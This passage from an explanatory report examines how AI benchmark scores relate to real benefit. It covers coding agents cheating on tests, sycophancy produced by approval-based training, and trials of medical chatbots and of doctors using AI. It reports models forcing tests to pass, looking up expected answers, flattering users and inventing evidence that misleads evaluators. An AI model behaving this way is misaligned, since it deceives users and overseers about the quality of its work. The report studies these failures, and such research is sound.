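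SWE-bench hides its tests from the agent, so it would be wrong to subtract these rates from SWE-bench scores. The rates are more relevant to programmers whose agents can access a project's tests. Those tests will rarely contradict a request outright, but one may well be out of date, and the programmer would want the agent to point that out.

### Three readings for one model

Cheating also makes it harder to measure what a model can do. METR (2026) had this problem in June when it tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on METR's software tasks. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In its standard set-up, it detected a higher rate of cheating with Sol than with any other public model it had evaluated.

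METR normally counts a run with cheating as a failure, which gives Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. If those runs count as successes, the estimate exceeds 270 hours. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because this removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

The choice changes the models' ranking. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, Sol would be far ahead of both.

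For a user who wanted the work done, a run in which the model looked up the expected answer is a failure, so 11.3 hours is the closest figure to what the model delivered on these tasks. It may understate Sol's capability, since Sol might have solved some of the tasks properly under a different prompt. The 270-hour figure includes credit for work the model did not do. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmark results and the general trend that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, although METR reports that it changed no conclusions as a result.

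### Whether stronger models cheat more

Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more often. But Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less often than the older and weaker Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a developer can evidently improve a model without making it cheat more.

How a developer trains a model may matter more than how capable the model is. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models tasks that offered both an honest solution and a shortcut. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the stronger models in the group, never took the shortcut, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero took it in 13.9% of cases. DeepSeek-V3, which starts from the same base model as R1-Zero, took it in 0.6%. The main difference is that DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, which means rewarding a model for good results, while V3 learned mostly from worked examples. Their training differed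 in other ways too, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. Each model faced only 40 single tasks and 35 chains of tasks, so a model that scored zero could still have a true rate of a few percent. Models that had hardly ever taken a shortcut did so more often on harder versions of the tasks.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite relation to capability. Agents were asked to build 30 large programs, such as a database, and could see tests of each feature by itself. Hidden tests then used the features in combination, as a real user would. Nearly all the agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but weaker models did much worse on the hidden ones. The paper measures reward hacking as the difference between the two scores. For the worst tenth of runs, this difference grew by about 27 points with every tenfold increase in program size.

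However, this measure also counts honest failure as hacking. An agent that builds each feature correctly but can't get them to work together has a large gap without having cheated, and weaker models would probably fail this way more often. The result is better evidence about what users receive than about hacking. The hidden tests are closer to real use than the visible ones, and the stronger models did better on them, so there was no reversal in these tasks.

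ImpossibleBench alters tests so that a correct patch fails them. An agent therefore serves the user best by reporting the conflict instead of forcing a pass, but more capable models generally forced a pass more often. This reverses the usual pattern of more capable models serving users better, but only on tasks whose tests contradict the request.

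## A chatbot trained on user approval

Most requests to a chatbot come with no test suite, so developers train it partly on whether people like its answers. This can lead to *sycophancy*, where the chatbot flatters users or agrees with them too readily. Users can then be more pleased with the chatbot even though its answers are worse.

### From a rating to a training signal

The usual way to train a model on people's opinions of its answers is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). It has three steps.

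1. People rate the model's answers or choose the better of two.
2. The developer trains a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those ratings, because asking a person about every answer would cost too much.
3. The chatbot writes many answers and the reward model scores them. An algorithm then adjusts the chatbot's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

It is easy to confuse whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time approves of it, and whether the reward model predicts that approval. The third step of training directly raises only the predicted approval. If people tend to approve of a certain kind of wrong answer, the reward model will score it highly and the chatbot will write more of it.

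In a hypothetical example, 100 tenants ask a chatbot whether they can get their deposits back, and each clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down right after reading the reply. Sixty are entitled to the money and 40 aren't, but none of them can check the law. A chatbot that tells everyone the truth gets a thumbs-up from 54 of the 60 and 12 of the 40, for a total of 66. A chatbot that tells everyone they are entitled to the money, and cites a statute, gets a thumbs-up from 54 of the 60 and 32 of the 40, for a total of 86. Training on these clicks favours the second chatbot, although it is only 60% accurate and the first is 100% accurate.

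The second chatbot may still be able to work out who is entitled, in which case it has the capability but doesn't use it. If the tenants gave their ratings after the tribunal's ruling, most of the 32 would probably change their minds, and the truthful chatbot would win.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

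OpenAI trains its chat models with several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company calls this an early assessment, and it reports no experiment that removes only the thumbs signal.

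Before the release, OpenAI had three sources of evidence about the model's behaviour:

- Benchmark results for mathematics, coding, personality and so on generally looked good.
- In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version, and they seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and sycophancy was not among the faults they explicitly reported.

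OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its release tests measured it. A few testers were uneasy about the update, but the test results were good, and the company released it because users in the A/B test had responded well.

The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up clicks, among other things, and the update had trained the model to earn those clicks. Satisfaction surveys that compare chatbots have a similar weakness.

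By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the model's previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process. It said that faults in a model's behaviour could now block a launch even when A/B results were good, and that hands-on testing would count for more. It also planned a trial phase for volunteers. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days before the longer account, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and says OpenAI will give long-term satisfaction more weight.

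Neither statement gives figures, so outsiders cannot tell how many users the update harmed or how badly. The episode is good evidence that a model can pass its developer's capability tests, please its users and still have a fault serious enough for the developer to withdraw it, but it is weaker evidence about what caused the fault.

### Answers that convince without being right

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested the mechanism under controlled conditions by measuring how often a model was correct, and how well people could judge its answers, before and after RLHF.

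In the reading comprehension task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run their own tests. The study recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python, and paid them more for correct verdicts.

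The researchers trained the reading model twice, each time with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare answers from two models. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. They chose this method because a pilot study had shown that people mostly relied on a few simple tests.

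| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' real accuracy barely rose in any of the three cases. In the reading task, the evaluator's verdict is also the answer a reader would come away with, so the error rate measures delivered performance directly. With the first reward model, the share of questions readers got right fell from 57.1% to 41.5%, worse than tossing a coin, even though the model's capability had hardly changed.

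The evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after RLHF, and they spent slightly longer on the programs written after it (558 seconds, up from 540). The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its faulty programs could pass every test an evaluator thought of. One such program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. The program written by the model before RLHF for the same problem passed 58.3%, but typically would have failed an evaluator's first check.

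When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct instead, accuracy improved and the models misled evaluators far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general. However, both models had only about 7 billion parameters and are long out of date. Evaluators with more time might also have caught more of the errors, though someone who clicks a thumbs-up under a chatbot's reply may well spend less than three minutes checking it.

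### What flattery does to users' judgment

Personal advice is even harder to check, because there is often no agreed right answer. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models with people and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often. The study also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had said yes in every case, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

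The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. On a seven-point scale, those with the endorsing chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points more "in the right" and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again.

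Nobody had judged these 800 conflicts independently, so some of the participants may have been in the right. The other two experiments avoid this problem because participants imagined themselves in disputes where the forum's users had found them at fault, and the effects there were larger. But all three experiments compare endorsement with disapproval and have no neutral condition, so part of the difference could come from the disapproving replies making people more apologetic than they would otherwise have been.

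A later study, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), did include a neutral chatbot, which presented several perspectives without taking sides. In an experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make users blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Cheng and colleagues used different measures, but this result is a reason to be careful about how much of the effect they found to attribute to flattery alone.

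### Warmth and accuracy

Cheng and colleagues also varied the tone of the replies in one experiment, and a friendly tone had no significant effect on how participants judged themselves. Their judgments depended on whether the reply endorsed their behaviour. This seems to suggest that developers can make a chatbot as warm as they like, as long as it doesn't endorse users' behaviour too much.

Training that changes a chatbot's tone may also change its content. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) told GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style without changing their meaning. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies and tested the models on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

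The original models had error rates of 4% to 35%, depending on the task. Warmth training added 7.4 percentage points on average, and 8.6 points on the medical questions. The gap between the warm and original models widened to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, and to 11.9 when the user expressed sadness. The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. Their error rates rose by at most 3 points and fell by as much as 13, so further training alone does not explain the warm models' extra errors.

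The warm models scored about as well as the originals on GSM8K and on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on MMLU. A developer who checked only these benchmarks would have seen little wrong with the other four. However, the study tested models, not users, and its models date from 2024. More elaborate training methods may avoid the loss.

### Sycophancy in 2026

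Developers now measure sycophancy more often, but the available scores don't show a steady improvement. According to *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), Anthropic's automated audits of its own models give Claude Opus 5.5 an average of 1.60 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 1.77 for Claude Opus 5. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) measured three generations of Google's Gemini models on a different scale. The average rose from 1.43 for Gemini 2.0 to 1.83 for Gemini 2.5, then fell to 1.48 for Gemini 3.0, which is statistically indistinguishable from the Gemini 2.0 score.

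A single score may also hide too much. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, gave models short moral stories, recorded whether each model called the action wrong or acceptable, and then had a scripted user push back. In some conversations the user stated the opposite opinion, and in others only questioned the verdict. The table shows how much more often four of the models changed their verdicts when the user pushed back than when the user didn't.

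| Model | User states the opposite opinion | User only questions the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | +38.1 points | +4.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +25.5 | +4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +13.1 | +21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 | +15.2 |

Claude Sonnet 5 can be either more or less sycophantic than the older Claude Sonnet 4.6, depending on what the user says. Across the ten models in the main analysis, the rankings under the two kinds of pushback were almost unrelated. Claude Opus 5 kept its verdicts under both.

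Models gave in to the user much more often on stories where their verdicts had varied across attempts. When the user stated an opinion, the effect was about 40 points larger for these stories than for those where a model had always given the same verdict. An average over mostly clear cases can therefore understate how easily a user with a difficult dilemma can change the model's verdict.

A model is sometimes right to change its answer. On arithmetic problems, Huang and Zhang found that one model reworked the problem under pressure and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any new work. A test that counts only changed answers would class both as sycophancy.

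### When people want warmth

Someone who tells a chatbot that a loved one has died may want comfort more than analysis. A warm reply may help this person, and a thumbs-up is then good evidence that it did. Approval is also useful when users can judge an answer for themselves. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

People seem to like sycophantic chatbots for reasons other than the quality of the advice. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without labels. Of these people, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, typically because it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. Those who preferred the challenging one more often said that it gave the most objective advice. In a separate experiment with 391 people, the sycophantic chatbot scored higher than the neutral one on emotional support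 but not significantly higher on practical advice and new perspectives, which suggests that users could tell comfort from information.

The same researchers ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people. Participants with the sycophantic chatbot found their conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards than those with the neutral one. They were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but did not spend significantly less time with other people. Some users might knowingly accept this small loss of satisfaction.

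Sycophancy is harder to defend when a user wants both comfort and a correct answer. A tenant who is upset about her deposit would probably like some sympathy, but she also needs to know whether she has a claim. Participants in the three-week trial reported stronger intentions to act on the sycophantic chatbot's advice, which makes any errors in it more harmful. The warmth-training study proposes training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, but did not test this remedy.

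## Medical advice to members of the public

Someone who asks a chatbot about a sudden, severe headache can check the reply no better than the tenant with her deposit could, and a wrong answer can do far more harm. Still, *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) cites a poll in which 32% of US adults had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of these users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a health professional.

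These users want to know what might be wrong and what to do about it. Medical staff use the term *triage* for the second question, which is how urgently a person needs care and what kind. Language models now pass medical licensing exams, but users still have to describe their symptoms and act on the reply.

### A trial with three chatbots and a control group

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a randomized trial with 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, one of them about a young man who gets a severe headache after a night out. The scenarios included irrelevant details, so participants had to work out which details mattered. The doctors revised each scenario until they agreed on the best of five courses of action: self-care, a routine appointment with a general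 practitioner, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions they would consider, and their combined lists became the answer key.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups each used a chatbot running on a different model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, the last of which searches the internet before it answers. The control group could use anything they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each participant completed at most two scenarios, and each group produced 600 responses. For every scenario, participants chose a course of action and named the conditions behind their choice. The conditions counted as correct if they included at least one from the answer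 key.

To measure capability, the researchers gave each model the full text of the scenarios and asked it the same questions. The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average, while people who used them did so in fewer than 34.5%.

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition (successes divided by failures) were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, a lead of roughly 13 percentage points. Uplift was therefore negative on this question, at least compared with people who were free to search the web. The control group was also more likely to name the "red flag" conditions, the serious ones that a doctor would want to rule out.

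The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases. Their users did so in fewer than 44.2%, which was not significantly different from the control group. Participants in all four groups tended to underestimate how serious the situation was. Much of the shortfall on this question comes from the models, which chose wrongly in 44% of cases even when given all the facts.

When the models triaged cases alone, GPT-4o chose the right course of action in 64.7% of them, Command R+ in 55.5% and Llama 3 in 48.8%. The trial's test statistics imply that each group of users scored within about two points of the control group, so the 16-point difference between models almost disappeared when people used them. Someone choosing one of these chatbots for help with triage would have learned little from how the models performed alone.

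The comparison on conditions may overstate the models' advantage, because a model can list half a dozen possibilities and needs only one match, while participants listed 1.33 conditions on average. The comparison on course of action doesn't have this problem, because models and people both had to pick one of five options. On that measure, the average gap between the models and their users was at least 12 points, although the difference was not statistically significant for Llama 3.

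### How the right condition got lost

Bean and colleagues also searched the conversations for conditions the chatbot had mentioned, which shows how much had gone wrong before users gave their final answers.

| Model | AI alone names a relevant condition | Chatbot mentions one in conversation | User names one in the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% |
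| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% |

GPT-4o's score falls by 29 points between the first column and the second, and by at least another 31 between the second and the third. If every correct final answer came from a conversation in which GPT-4o had mentioned a relevant condition, then 34.5 ÷ 65.7, or about 53%, of those conversations led to a correct answer. This is an upper limit, give or take a few points for sampling error, because the share is lower if some users thought of the right condition by themselves. So in about half or more of the conversations where GPT-4o had mentioned a relevant condition, the user did not include one in the final answer.

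Users had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were in the answer key. Of the conditions users then listed, 38.7% were in the key, hardly better than picking from the chatbots' suggestions at random.

The researchers read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario, to see what happened earlier in the conversations. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the information needed to identify the condition. In 7 of these, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked. Several users asked only closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which gave the chatbot little opportunity to suggest other causes.

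The chatbots also made mistakes. In two conversations, a chatbot started with a correct answer and added wrong ones after the user supplied more details. In two others, the chatbot focused on a single term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". One chatbot recommended calling an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency line in the same conversation.

In the most alarming example, two users sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed on the surface of the brain. One received advice to lie down in a dark room, and the other received the correct advice, to seek emergency care. Both users had described their symptoms about equally well, so the failure occurred at the second step in the chain from score to benefit, doing the task on this request. The first user could hardly have guessed that slightly different wording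 would have produced the right answer.

Some users coped better. A few steered the chatbot away from a mistake, and one seems to have deliberately held back information to check the chatbot's suggestions against it. Two others trusted the chatbot partly because it seemed human. One of them explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

### Exam questions and simulated patients

A developer who wanted to predict these results without recruiting 1,298 people could have tried two cheaper tests. Bean and colleagues tried both.

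The first was MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing exam questions, from which the researchers selected 236 about the conditions in their scenarios. The models mostly reached the human pass mark of about 60%. In 56 of 60 comparisons, they scored higher on the exam questions than their users did in the trial. The exam scores were largely uncorrelated with the users' results. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right. Some of the exam scores are based on very few questions (6 for tinnitus and 10 for subarachnoid haemorrhage), so the weak correlation may partly reflect noise.

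In the second test, GPT-4o took the place of the participants. It received a scenario and an instruction to act as a patient without medical knowledge, then consulted one of the three chatbots. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of 300 conversations and chose the right course of action in 57.3%, considerably better than the human participants.

A test whose scores are too high can still be useful if it shows which scenarios people will find difficult. To check this, the researchers fitted a line for each model to predict the real users' score on a scenario from the simulated users' score. A slope of 1 would mean that a 10-point rise in the simulated score goes with a 10-point rise in the real one, and a slope of 0 would mean that the two are unrelated.

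| Model | Slope for course of action | Slope for relevant conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

The simulation had no predictive value for relevant conditions. The slopes for the course of action are slightly more encouraging than they look, because simulated users nearly always got a scenario right in all ten attempts or in none. The slope of 0.33 for GPT-4o therefore means that its real users did roughly 33 points better on the scenarios that simulated users always got right than on those they always got wrong. This helps somewhat in finding the difficult scenarios, but each slope is based on only ten scenarios, and only the one for GPT-4o is clearly above zero.

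### How far the trial carries

The participants were not ill. They read about symptoms in a written case and received £2.25 for taking part. Real patients have more reason to persist with a chatbot, but they also have to notice their symptoms, and they may be frightened or in pain. The conditions were common, so people may have recognised some of them without help. A chatbot might have helped more with rarer diseases.

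The scores were low even though the marking was lenient. The answer key combined lists from four doctors, and the scoring allowed for misspellings and did not penalize wrong suggestions.

Rebecca Payne, the trial's lead doctor, said in a statement from Bangor University that AI "just isn't ready to take on the role of the physician" and warned that asking a chatbot about symptoms can be dangerous. The haemorrhage example supports her warning. But chatbot users chose the right course of action about as often as the control group, so the trial does not show that asking a chatbot led to worse decisions about care than searching the web.

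The study's most obvious limit is that all three models date from 2024. Bean and colleagues call their results a lower bound because newer or specialised models would probably know more. They add that it is unclear whether the extra knowledge would help users or only widen the gap between what the models know and what users learn from them.

### Newer systems and real patients

No known study has repeated this trial with models from 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear whether the gap has shrunk. Several newer studies tested chatbots with members of the public or real patients, but they measured other things.

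Google has tested systems that ask questions before giving advice. Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, ran four studies with 163 people in total and found that participants valued these questions even when they delayed the answer by several turns. In a randomized, blinded comparison, participants rated the question-asking chatbot as more helpful and more relevant than an ordinary one. These ratings do not measure the accuracy of the advice.

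*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) offered 5,960 US adults either a plain chatbot or one of two agents that take the user through a fixed series of steps to prepare for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive than the chatbot's, better suited to the patient's health, and about equally safe. Users of the agents also felt prepared more often. Because every group had an AI system, the study can compare these designs with each other but cannot show whether any of them is better than a search engine.

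In 2025, 98 patients at a Boston clinic discussed their symptoms with AMIE, Google's history-taking chatbot, before an appointment. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports that the clinicians who monitored the conversations never had to stop one for safety reasons, though they flagged one invented statement and clarified five other cases. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports that the chatbot's suggestions included the eventual diagnosis in more than half of cases. The study had no comparison group, as Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) points out, so it cannot measure how much the chatbot helped. The patients were also about to see a doctor, who could correct any mistake.

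There is better evidence that a chatbot's advice can change patients' care. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports on a month-long randomized trial in a large public hospital in China, with more than 10,000 outpatient visits. The researchers gave some patients access to a chatbot before they saw the doctor, and the decisions that patients and doctors reached shifted in the direction of the chatbot's advice. Many participants in the UK trial did not take up the advice they got, but enough of these patients did to affect their care, which benefits them only if the advice is good.

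Even products made to give medical advice sometimes give bad advice. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer feature that offers guidance on how urgently to seek care. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it on vignettes written by clinicians in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. It recommended too little care in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. In borderline cases, its recommendations also shifted, mostly towards less urgent care, when the vignette mentioned friends or relatives who played down the symptoms.

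A reply, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), argues that the test format causes part of this error. Changing only the answer format could move a model from 0% to 100% correct on a single case. Much of the apparent error in free-form conversations arose when graders had to fit open answers to a fixed scale. If so, the 51.6% is an unreliable estimate of how often ChatGPT Health would fail a real patient. This doesn't show that the advice is safe. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, three models answered patients' questions about breathing problems, and even the best, GPT-5.5, underestimated the urgency of some cases.

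### When the chatbot has to ask

In all of these vignettes, the model gets a finished description, whereas patients may start with a few vague words. Doctors take a history by asking about symptoms, past illnesses and medicines until they have something to work with. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, cite a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the referral letter and history alone led to the diagnosis that was eventually accepted for 66 of them. They call the distance between a vague or misleading complaint and a problem a clinician can act on the *preformulation gap*.

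To see how current models handle it, the researchers wrote four short scripts that begin harmlessly. In one, a patient is vomiting and suspects food poisoning, and only later mentions having diabetes, skipping an insulin injection and breathing strangely. Together these suggest diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. In July 2026, they ran the scripts on three models chosen to resemble ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

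In 9 of 12 conversations, the model's first reply recommended home care before the patient had answered any question. For the vomiting patient, one model suggested toast and bananas. None of the three models asked about long-term illnesses or regular medicines. Once the patient said they had skipped their insulin, all three recognised the danger and recommended urgent care, so they had the medical knowledge but had been missing this information. When a patient's first message described an alarming symptom, chest pain, all three began with warnings and questions.

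A short instruction to ask questions before giving advice reduced the number of conversations with premature home-care advice from 9 to none. It did less to bring out the decisive fact, the patient's diabetes. In a second set of runs, another language model played the patient and revealed clinical facts only when asked. The diabetes came up before the script forced its disclosure in one of three conversations without the instruction and in none of three with it. These results show that a model can ask more questions without asking the right one, but the numbers are tiny, with one run per script and condition, and the researchers had no human doctor do the same task for comparison.

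CARE-Bench, the benchmark by Hua and colleagues that supplied the poll figures above, tests the same skill on a larger scale. It contains 500 cases, reconstructed from medical conversations, in which the patient reveals the facts in up to three stages. At each stage, a model must choose whether to ask for more information, recommend self-care, recommend a non-urgent appointment or send the patient to urgent care. The researchers tested 11 models on 269 of these stages. When the right action was to ask for more information, the models did so in only 19.0% of their replies, or in 33.5% when instructed to be brief, safe and focused on action. Most often, they recommended a non-urgent appointment instead.

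The low figures may leave out some replies that asked questions. CARE-Bench assigns each reply a single action, so a reply that gives advice first and asks questions at the end may count as advice. In the four-script study, 8 of the 12 first replies asked at least three relevant questions, and several of these also gave advice. CARE-Bench also limited the length of replies, which may have affected 14% of those without the instruction, and questions at the end would be cut off first. However, a sick person may stop reading before reaching questions at the end of a reply.

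Accuracy was higher at the final stage, when the patient had revealed everything. In the public half of the test set, it averaged 73.9% with the instruction, compared with 58.4% across all stages. Some of this difference is because the final stage seldom calls for a question, and asking questions was what the models did worst.

The models also differed in the kinds of mistakes they made, as these results with the instruction show:

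| Model | Correct action | Failed to recommend professional care when needed | Recommended professional care when not yet warranted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63.9% | 17.8% | 35.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 62.1% | 4.8% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 56.1% | 5.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini Pro | 46.1% | 63.7% | 14.6% |

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, did slightly better than the larger Claude model, but the results are too uncertain to rank the models reliably. Which model is best for patients also depends on how much worse it is to miss an illness than to send a healthy person to the doctor. GPT-5.5 rarely told people who needed care not to seek it, but it recommended many unnecessary appointments.

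*ELICITED* (Zhu, Shi and Zhou, 2026) tested how much models find out when they have time to ask questions. Eleven models interviewed simulated patients based on records of real emergency-department visits. After six questions, every model had learned 53% or 54% of the facts that the patient could report. After ten, the range was 58.1% to 68.0%, with GPT-5.6 at 66.1% and Claude Fable 5 at 63.9%. Those two models had found out only about half of the patient's medical history and medicines.

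MedGemma-1.5-4B, a medical model with only 4 billion parameters, drew out 67.7%, more than either of them. When all the models received the same completed interview, Claude Fable 5 was best at judging how urgent the case was. A benchmark that supplies all the facts would therefore rank Claude Fable 5 first and would not show that a much smaller model gets slightly more information from the patient.

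Some missing facts don't matter. In the sample interviews that Zhu and colleagues generated to build the benchmark, ten rounds brought out 66% of all facts but 86% of those marked as important for triage. But real patients may be harder to interview. In the UK trial, simulated patients identified a relevant condition far more often than people using the same chatbots.

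## Doctors working with diagnostic AI

In some experiments, doctors with AI did worse than the AI by itself, even though a doctor who accepts the AI's good ideas and rejects its mistakes should do better than either alone. Members of the public struggled to tell a chatbot's good suggestions from its bad ones, but doctors should find this easier because they know which symptoms matter.

### Two experiments in which doctors gained little

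*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial run in late 2023 with 50 US physicians. Each had an hour to work through up to six cases. The cases came from real patients and had never been made public, so GPT-4 can't have seen them in training. All the physicians could use their usual resources, such as Google or a medical reference site, and half could also use GPT-4. For each case, the physicians named three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. Graders scored every part without knowing who had used GPT-4.

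The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8, so a modest benefit is possible but a large one is unlikely. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%.

Goh and colleagues suspect that prompting explains much of this. They had refined their own prompt over several rounds, whereas the physicians got no training. Of the 25 physicians in the GPT-4 group, 9 had used a chatbot like it once or never. The researchers suggest teaching doctors to prompt, or building ready-made prompts into hospital software. But they didn't measure how the physicians weighed GPT-4's advice. The physicians may have received worse answers than the researchers did, or they may have ignored good ones. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* likewise treats the proposed explanations as untested hypotheses.

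GPT-4's score of 92% is also rather uncertain because it comes from three runs on six cases. Its lead over the physicians who worked without it could be anywhere from 2 to 30 points. The scoring also rewards thorough written answers, which take a chatbot seconds and a physician several minutes.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) studied how doctors weigh advice by having radiologists read chest X-rays with or without an AI's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history, which the AI had not seen. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026), which reuses the data, reports that the full dataset covers 227 radiologists and 324 X-rays, and that in one part of the experiment, 159 radiologists each read 60 X-rays, 15 under each of the four conditions. The radiologists stated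 how probable each abnormality was, so the researchers could estimate how much the AI's prediction influenced them.

The clinical history improved the radiologists' performance, but on average the AI's predictions did not. Bean and colleagues, apparently referring to this experiment, add that radiologists did worse than the AI alone whether or not they had its help.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the missing gain to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated those predictions as independent of what they had seen themselves. As a made-up example, suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease, and the AI flags sick patients nine times as often as healthy ones. If the flag is independent evidence, it raises the odds from 1:1 to 9:1, a probability of 90%. A radiologist who gives the flag too little weight might estimate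 only 75%.

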